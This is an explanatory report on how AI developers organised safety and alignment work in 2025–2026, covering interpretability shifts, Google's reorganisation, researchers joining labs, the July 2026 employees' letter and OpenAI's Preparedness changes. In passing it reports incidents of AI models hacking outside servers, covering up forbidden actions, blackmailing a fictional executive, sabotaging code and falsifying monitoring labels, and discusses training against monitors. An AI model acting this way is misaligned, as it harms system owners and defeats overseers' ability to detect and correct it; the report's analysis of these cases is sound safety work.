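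Incidents were the other source of pressure on Anthropic's team. After Claude models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" and what had prompted their actions. Interpretability researchers could help answer both questions, but the investigations took up much of their time.

The change makes sense if dangerous models are close, because partial tools that developers can use now are more useful than a complete theory that arrives too late. Anthropic already uses some of the new methods in its production monitors, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. But the change slows progress towards a full explanation, which might have been the best way to check a model that was hiding its aims. Leike's old worry that training a model against interpretability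 tools would ruin the tools also applies. Using a monitor only to raise an alarm avoids the worst of this, but developers will be tempted to train away whatever sets it off.

### Google's reorganisation and the dispute over independence

In August 2026 Google changed the leadership above its alignment team. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and led it since, gave up daily management to become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

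Pichai told staff that the company had to "accelerate all this work". DeepMind was already under strain, as *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described that month. One executive now answers for both the research and the product, which could help safety researchers get their methods into Gemini, but that executive also has a strong reason to release models quickly.

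Google then moved its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. The team, which tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, appears to be separate from ASAT.

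According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Blueprint for Free Speech, some team members feared losing contact with Gemini's developers and so missing the right questions to ask. Several requested transfers to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models.

Google's reply could be right, since staff in a central division may have a wider view and do not report to the people whose model they are testing. But this division also defends the company's interests before governments, so a tester there could face pressure over findings that complicate its lobbying. The refusals to transfer suggest that the people who knew the work best expected the move to make it harder.

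Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over Google's agreement with the Pentagon for classified AI work, which about 600 employees reportedly opposed. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that Turner objected to a lack of safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He spent months pressing for stronger restrictions. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he approached senior people, including Jeff Dean, then one of Google's most senior AI scientists, and proposed a framework that was not evaluated.

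Turner's dispute was about what customers may do with AI, not whether the AI follows its developers' intentions. It is still a useful test of how much a safety researcher's objection counts when a valuable contract is at stake, and Google signed the contract despite the objection.

### Other developers

It is harder to tell who does alignment work at the other companies, because a company without a prominent alignment team may still have people doing the work, spread across its research and product groups.

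Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024, went furthest in merging alignment research with the rest of a company's work. It announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product and that it would develop safety and capabilities together. That plan draws no clear line between alignment researchers and other staff.

Meta, Microsoft and xAI each published a policy in 2025 for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. These policies commit the companies to certain assessments, but outsiders would also need to know how many people carry them out, whom those people report to and whether they can delay a release. These questions are practical for Meta because, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, one of its models was among those that broke into other companies' servers in July 2026.

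Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download the weights of many of their models, so outside researchers can study those models without the developer's permission. Ayonrinde's improved lens, for example, has a public demonstration that runs on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This access partly compensates when a developer says little about its own safety work, but it doesn't give outsiders the training data or a chance to correct a model before its release.

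### What the teams publish and what they keep back

Anthropic's website lists 51 posts by its alignment team, 35 by its interpretability team and 38 by its Frontier Red Team. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an outside survey, lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind. These counts are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's totals mix short posts with long papers and cover more than one year, while the survey gives only a selection. DeepMind's team also advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, which a count of its own papers would largely miss.

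The two companies choose what to publish for somewhat different reasons. Anthropic has put effort into vivid demonstrations, such as an exercise in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. In remarks that Willison quoted, a member of its alignment team said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. In July 2026 Anthropic published four more case studies, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI or coached whistleblowers.

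Farquhar and Shah say their team prefers producing knowledge to advocacy. While other researchers were showing that training on a model's chain of thought can go wrong, DeepMind studied when it is risky. The team also designs measurements that regulators could apply to any company. Outside overseers need both kinds of work, because a startling example may persuade a government to act but doesn't give a regulator enough information to write a rule.

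Both companies withhold much of the information an overseer would want about a specific model. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their work on developing mitigations is unpublished, as are the debate experiments. Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons, since a detailed account of a filter can help people evade it. But secrecy about the filters also means that outsiders have to trust the company's own view of how well they work.

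Anthropic has begun to publish figures about itself as well as research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. Outsiders lacked this kind of compute information when they tried to check OpenAI's 20% pledge. To help with such checks, the figures would have to separate alignment from other research and use the same definitions every year. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators verify its numbers from inside the company.

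Staff are another source of information, but DeepMind's contracts discourage them from speaking. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, summarises a Washington Post report from that November about a non-disparagement clause that many employees at its London laboratory signed when they were hired. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some openly criticised it. Wilkins does not mention any threat to take away pay that staff had already earned, which was the harshest part of OpenAI's old exit terms. It is unclear whether Google would enforce the clause, or legally could. One employee thought this hardly mattered, because the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

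## Researchers moving into the labs and the debate over it, 2023 to 2026

Clauses like the one in DeepMind's London contracts do more harm to outside oversight when more of the field works under them. Between 2023 and 2026, many of the best-known alignment researchers worked for AI companies, and some who had spent years outside these companies joined them. The evidence shows that developers strongly attract researchers, but nobody has measured this well.

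### How many people, and where they went

The AI safety field is small enough that a few dozen researchers moving into the labs can change it. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and the others worked on governance and similar subjects. McAleese listed the organisations in the field, including AI developers, and estimated the safety staff at each. Developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so the total is rough and no reliable figure exists for the share of the field they employ.

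That share also depends on which staff are included. Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI covered only AGI safety staff, while Google's much larger AI responsibility team also worked on misuse and other present-day harms.

A company's total head count is a poor guide to how much safety work it does. On 28 July 2026 LinkedIn listed 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind, according to a tally in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. If everyone in McAleese's count had worked at these three companies, they would have made up about 4% of the staff. Developers can therefore employ much of the world's alignment expertise even though alignment researchers are a small minority at each company.

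AI researchers were moving into industry long before alignment was a common career. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. These figures cover all of AI, and safety researchers may have behaved differently.

Moves between companies have favoured Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These figures come from SignalFire's own tracking of careers and cover all engineers, most of whom don't work on safety. Leike, Schulman and Vallone, who are among the best-known safety researchers, also left OpenAI for Anthropic. Schulman soon left, and by July 2026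 he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company.

Some researchers who change jobs join AI developers, and others join nonprofits. Joe Carlsmith led a research team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, global health and farm animal welfare, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025. Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that two of his colleagues had left for nonprofits the same year, Tom Davidson for Forethought and Lukas Finnveden for Redwood Research.

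### Pay, compute and access to models

Researchers who stay outside usually give up a lot of money. One reader of Carlsmith's announcement put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid employee earned about $184,000 in 2023, according to a public filing that omits staff employed by a related company. The comparison is rough, because the Anthropic figure is informal and covers technical staff in general.

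Employees' shares can be worth more than their salaries. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Some of this money may eventually pay for outside research. An Anthropic employee said in late 2025 that the company would match donations of shares three to one for early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. But most employees had had few chances to sell, and some readers worried that the money would arrive too late to affect how companies built the most dangerous systems. The money would also make outside groups dependent on the success of a company they were supposed to scrutinise.

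The gap in compute is old too. Ahmed and his co-authors calculated that the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times as large as the average academic one. Grants and downloadable weights help outsiders, but they don't give them access to models that developers keep private. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the prototype and cut off even its own researchers' access (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

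Access may also be more valuable now than a few years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that it was not worth slowing down to study the models of 2023 because they were not capable enough of deceiving people or acting on their own. He compares such research to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. If he is right, a researcher might have had much more to gain from joining a developer in 2026 than in 2023.

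### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should think and behave. He believed this might be the most useful thing he could do, but said he was not sure. He also wanted to see up close how AI companies work, after years of writing about them from a distance.

Carlsmith raised the objection to his own job that most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their instructions, even ones as simple as "Do not take over the world." Better instructions do not help with those models. He has some sympathy with this view, but thinks a model could also do great harm while following a badly written document. There are also many cases between clear obedience and clear defiance, and what the document says may affect how well training instils it.

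His essay is unusual because he joined the company while severely criticizing the whole industry. He gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic itself might cause or contribute to that outcome, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

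### Working for a company that may do harm

Anthropic competes with other developers, which adds to the pressure on all of them to move faster. People who think the company makes the world more dangerous have a reason not to work there. Carlsmith's best guess is that it does more good than harm, because it can test safety methods on frontier models and publish the results, set an example for the industry, and warn people when it finds something alarming. He also feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic.

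That thought experiment is weaker than it looks, as Carlsmith partly concedes in a footnote. Anyone imagining a world without Anthropic also has to imagine what its staff would do instead. Some would be at OpenAI or Google, but others might be at universities, nonprofits or government institutes that badly need them. Carlsmith also distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic making choices that would cripple its business.

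Carlsmith thinks people can take a job without first settling the question. In his view, an employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, good or bad, but some people can push hard enough in a better direction to make their own work worthwhile. He gives Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, two safety researchers at Anthropic, as likely examples.

One commenter found the essay incredible: "it reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the company, and thought Carlsmith could achieve more as a diplomat, lobbyist or public advocate for a treaty to restrain all AI developers. Many more readers disagreed with this comment than agreed, and one pointed out that Carlsmith might weigh the arguments differently. Carlsmith had in fact discussed what he calls capability restraint, meaning ways to slow or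 stop the development of more powerful AI. He supports it, but thinks somebody also has to work out how to make AI safe in the extra time this provides. He adds that companies can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

This answers the claim that safety researchers should work only on restraint. It doesn't show that Carlsmith could do more at Anthropic than by campaigning for a treaty. He chose not to publish his comparison with other jobs, which probably decided the matter, so readers can assess only his general argument.

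### Too many researchers in one place

Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Its researchers may come to think alike, people who hope to work there may hesitate to criticise it, and everyone suffers if the company fails. He replies that his particular job suits Anthropic better than anywhere else, and that it helps to have many colleagues who share his concerns. He otherwise accepts the drawbacks, saying he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

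This answer leaves more unresolved than Carlsmith's others. A researcher deciding whether to move can reasonably conclude that one more departure hardly affects the outside world. But if fifty people reach the same conclusion, a government institute may have nobody left who has trained a large model. Many of them would not have chosen that result, even though none made an obvious mistake. Carlsmith recognizes some of this, since he lists the concentration of talent among the reasons that Anthropic might do more harm than good.

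### Speech, money and apparent endorsement

Carlsmith was a prolific public writer, so he settled the rules on what he could say publicly before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he writes specifically about his work there. He can publish anything else freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. He expects confidential information and social pressure to have some effect on his writing, and says he would treat serious interference with it as a strong reason to leave.

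These terms are much better than OpenAI's old exit agreements. Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements too, but Carlsmith reports that it has dropped them and no longer enforces the old ones. Still, the company controls what he can say about how it writes and applies Claude's constitution, the subject on which his testimony would be most useful to an outside overseer. His years of published work also put him in a strong position to negotiate, so a junior researcher might not get the same terms.

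Other readers cared less about whether Carlsmith could speak than about whether it would make any difference. One argued that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his view of the risks, but the company's official lobbying did not reflect it. This reader wanted the employees to question Anthropic's policy staff and leaders directly. Carlsmith thought he would probably push harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

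A gradual change of mind is harder to protect against. Carlsmith published his main views before he joined, so he and his readers can compare his later views with them. He also plans to stay in contact with people who disagree with the company. But he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. That is sensible, but it will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether he changed his mind because he learned something or because he adapted to the people around him.

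The sharpest exchange was about money. One critic thought anyone who might have to call a model unsafe should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. An Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed the value of his shares affecting his arguments inside the company, and that friends and status probably influenced him more. Another reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that there isn't one.

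In a fuller answer, Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, especially if Anthropic ever had to consider leaving the race. He decided to take the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. Besides donations, his reasons included the freedom to change careers, helping his family and possibly having children. Refusing the shares would have made him a more credible judge of risk. But if only safety staff had to give up equity, their jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable, and Anthropic would probably lose some good candidates. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would solve much of this problem, but the company would have to agree.

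The last concern is that a respected researcher who joins a company lends it credibility. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to limit this effect by stating exactly what he did and did not endorse. He trusts Anthropic more than some of its competitors and acknowledges that taking the job conveys this. But few people will read a long essay with 25 footnotes, and many more will hear that another prominent critic of AI development has joined an AI company.

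He also wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. Readers asked what conditions would justify that. Holden Karnofsky, who also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, had answered a similar question in an interview, speaking only for himself. He said he would stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. In less certain cases, he would want to know what stopping would achieve, since other companies might follow or might dismiss it and carry on. If insiders think this way, their willingness to stop depends partly on whether anyone outside can make competitors stop too.

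### The case for concentration and the case for dispersal

Besides access, those who favour concentration can argue that alignment researchers working together can check each other's ideas quickly and use the same tools. They also learn the details of a company's training process, which takes time. If a decisive run starts with little warning, a government cannot hire people that week and expect them to understand it. The researchers who noticed Mythos Preview's imaginary reviewer were useful because they were already reading what it wrote during training.

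Amodei (2026) also believes that researchers influence the industry by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He considers this part of a "Race to the Top", in which firms compete to be safer.

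The effect is plausible, but Amodei doesn't say in this passage which practices spread or which companies adopted them. The researchers he describes had influence because they could still refuse an offer, and they lose some of it once they accept, particularly if most of their pay is in shares they can't yet sell. The effect also depends on there being several attractive employers, so it doesn't justify gathering everyone at the safest one. Amodei admits that it works best when Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

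The strongest reason to spread researchers out is that somebody has to check what the companies say about themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition between a few barely regulated companies is dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. An insider can answer many technical questions about a proposal like Amodei's, but even a good answer will not easily persuade someone with Karpf's doubts.

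Spreading researchers across organisations also protects research that a company might abandon. Within about a year of each other, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved from trying to fully explain neural networks to more immediate interpretability work. Their reasons were good, but if nearly everyone with the relevant skills had worked at those two companies, few people would have been left to continue the earlier work. OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team had a similar effect within that company.

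Warnings from employees carry weight because a slowdown would cost them money, and an engineer who holds shares can tell colleagues that they would all lose by it. But much of the public assumes that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. A warning is probably most effective when it comes from both informed insiders and outsiders who have no financial stake in AI.

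The right split of researchers between AI companies and outside oversight depends on how many already work in each. The first few alignment researchers at a company can change how it trains its models. The two-hundredth will add much less there, but could transform a small evaluator or government office that had enough access and compute for useful work. Without that access, many good researchers will reasonably prefer to work at the companies.

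### The employees' letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, insiders faced a large test of what they could achieve together. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. A week later, staff from the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

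The letter describes "a real risk" that once AI systems automate AI research, AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says that society may need to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

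The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

One version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of alignment Anca Dragan at Google and Summer Yue at Meta. The number had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Leike, Schulman and Sutskever, who had all led alignment work at OpenAI, signed while at three different companies.

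The researcher Andrew Trask compared 1,095 early signatures with LinkedIn's staff numbers for the three largest groups. The table is based on his figures, which Zvi reproduces:

| Company | Share of the three companies' staff | Share of their signatures | Proportion of its own staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 50% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 32% | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | 18% | 1.9% |

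The staff numbers cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so the percentages do not show how many safety researchers signed. Support was uneven across the three companies. Anthropic employed about a fifth of their combined staff but supplied half of the signatures. That fits the view that worried researchers have gathered there, but it was also easier to sign at a company whose chief executive had done so.

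Some critics thought the letter was too cautious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, was glad that it existed but called it "softpedaling". He objected especially to the suggestion that security measures and better oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Zvi agreed with much of this but thought such wording would have lost many signatures.

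One of Zvi's readers doubted the letter would work. He argued that employees' letters succeed when employees pressure their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. This letter tried to change US policy, and he compared it to physicists' unsuccessful petitions against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because politicians know they lack expertise, and a credible public warning gives them political cover to act.

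OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and senior managers signed it, so it was not a case of staff forcing a reluctant company to change course. It is better evidence on whether the companies' experts and leaders can influence a government when they speak together.

Their influence over each other was easier to see. On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He borrowed the letter's title, linked to the letter and went further than it had, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Amodei said he had changed his mind because of faster progress towards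 AI that builds AI and the Hugging Face incident. The letter may have made it easier for him to speak, but its effect cannot be separated from the effect of those two developments.

The government was much less receptive. President Trump replied two days later that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He regarded AI mainly as a contest with China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Congress remained divided and inactive.

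On 29 September the White House announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu describes it as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline came closest to what the employees had requested because it was international, but it doesn't let the two governments verify how fast either country's companies are advancing.

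On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu does not say in the summary who gave the warnings or exactly what they covered. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI recognised a danger in time but could not get the company to act on it. That is more direct evidence of how much influence insiders have than a letter the chief executives willingly endorsed.

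By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*. When Amodei outlined possible legislation at the end of November, Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed it as regulatory capture, by which he meant rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

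By then, many employees had become more worried. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Many staff at the two companies believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei confirmed part of this account. Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks. These were significant delays in a close race, but far less than those employees wanted.

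## OpenAI's later reorganisations of safety work, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's staff grew more worried about its models while the company kept changing who was responsible for making them safe. Between early 2025 and August 2026, two heads of its Preparedness team moved to other jobs. OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team and put its other safety teams under a research executive. In August 2026, it paused part of its training on safety grounds for the first time.

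### How OpenAI divided its safety work

The basic structure of OpenAI's safety work dates from 2023. Dave Willner stepped down as head of trust and safety that July, and OpenAI eventually gave up looking for a successor. It replaced his division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Superalignment, which lasted until May 2024, worked on AI smarter than people. Safety Systems was responsible for releasing models safely, and Preparedness assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe.

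Safety Systems worked most closely with the products. Johannes Heidecke took it over from Weng in 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and the tests for dangerous capabilities that Preparedness needed, so the two teams' work overlapped.

The Preparedness team worked under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework originally covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models' ability to act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches one.

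By 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, was responsible for deciding which safeguards a model needed. A company spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". The board's Safety and Security Committee could then make recommendations to the full board. Altman had left that committee by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a director and Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair.

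OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Some reporters called it the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says its purpose was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description that sounds more like alignment research: making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Mission Alignment had seven people when it closed, compared with about 25 at Superalignment, so it was probably never a full replacement.

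### Turnover at Preparedness in 2025

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024, when the company moved Mądry to other research. Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily operations. In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on an OpenAI team that applied AI to healthcare. OpenAI had not publicly announced his move or Mądry's.

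An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, now shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group handled all the governance. The company had therefore already spread its work on catastrophic risks across several teams 16 months before newspapers reported the end of the Preparedness team.

Outsiders found this arrangement hard to follow. Shortly after Obsolete asked about Candela, OpenAI published a new version of its framework, which described how the Safety Advisory Group worked but did not name its members. The group's chair would change every year, which OpenAI said would balance experience with fresh perspectives. The yearly change also makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to hold responsible.

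Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased with the new framework but noticed that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests help estimate what a determined person could get from a model, which ordinary tests may understate. That same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Nobody has shown that the change of leader caused either decision, but outsiders no longer had an obvious person to ask about them.

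By December 2025, OpenAI again wanted a single leader for its preparedness work, which had apparently gone without a permanent head for most of the year. In *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, Rogelberg (2025) reported Altman's warning that the job would be stressful.

### Arrivals, departures and a closure in early 2026

In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on users in mental distress and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and its reasoning models, left for Anthropic's alignment team. Her research addressed one of the most urgent problems with OpenAI's current products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, some chatbot users had taken their own lives, several families had filed lawsuits and the US Senate had held hearings.

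The next month Dylan Scandinaro moved from AI safety work at Anthropic to the vacant post at OpenAI's Preparedness team. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and wrote that there was not much time to prepare. OpenAI had recently rated a new coding model "high" risk for cybersecurity.

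OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment at about the same time, after 16 months. It moved the seven staff to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The company was then concentrating on ChatGPT. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's research as saying that work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the criticism. If the criticism was right, a small team with a broad purpose and no product would have been especially vulnerable.

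### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026 Heidecke told staff he was leaving, after a reorganisation that merged OpenAI's safety and research teams. According to a memo from Chen obtained by WIRED, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reported to Chen, so Chen was now ultimately responsible for both developing new models and checking their safety.

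The merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to The Next Web. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that Scandinaro was still head of Preparedness when the merger became public.

Achiam had resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. Agarwal left in July too, and in August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* places these exits among a wider group of departures, including those of the chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer, before OpenAI's planned share offering. One Axios source called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

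There is little public evidence on why each safety leader left, so the exits cannot all be assumed to be protests. OpenAI still lost a lot of experience. Heidecke had been there since 2021 and Agarwal for about six years. Within a few weeks, the company lost the latest permanent head of Safety Systems, the former head of Mission Alignment, and the person who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

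### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the decision came just days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that OpenAI had presented the change as a way to simplify the company.

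OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had repeated the story without first asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

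In both accounts, specialists divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still make up a team. After only about five months in charge of Preparedness, Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the change.

A model that is good at hacking and can also improve itself may be more dangerous than either specialist's assessment would suggest, so someone has to put the assessments together. OpenAI says that person is Jain, who in July was also running Safety Systems on an interim basis. The Next Web thought that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

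The Next Web also wrote that Preparedness used to decide when a model had reached a critical threshold. By 2025, however, the Safety Advisory Group was deciding on safeguards. That committee's future and membership probably matter more than whether Preparedness keeps its name.

### The pause in August 2026

OpenAI slowed its training that summer because of the Hugging Face break-in by its own agents and cybersecurity tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical threshold.

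A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

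OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the framework's threshold. The framework also required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped a comparable commitment to pause that February, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on. OpenAI had made its commitment in 2023, before any of its models came close to the threshold, and the commitment still had an effect after most of the people responsible for the framework had moved on.

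A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, explained the wider slowdown. Right after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then allowed this work to resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned.

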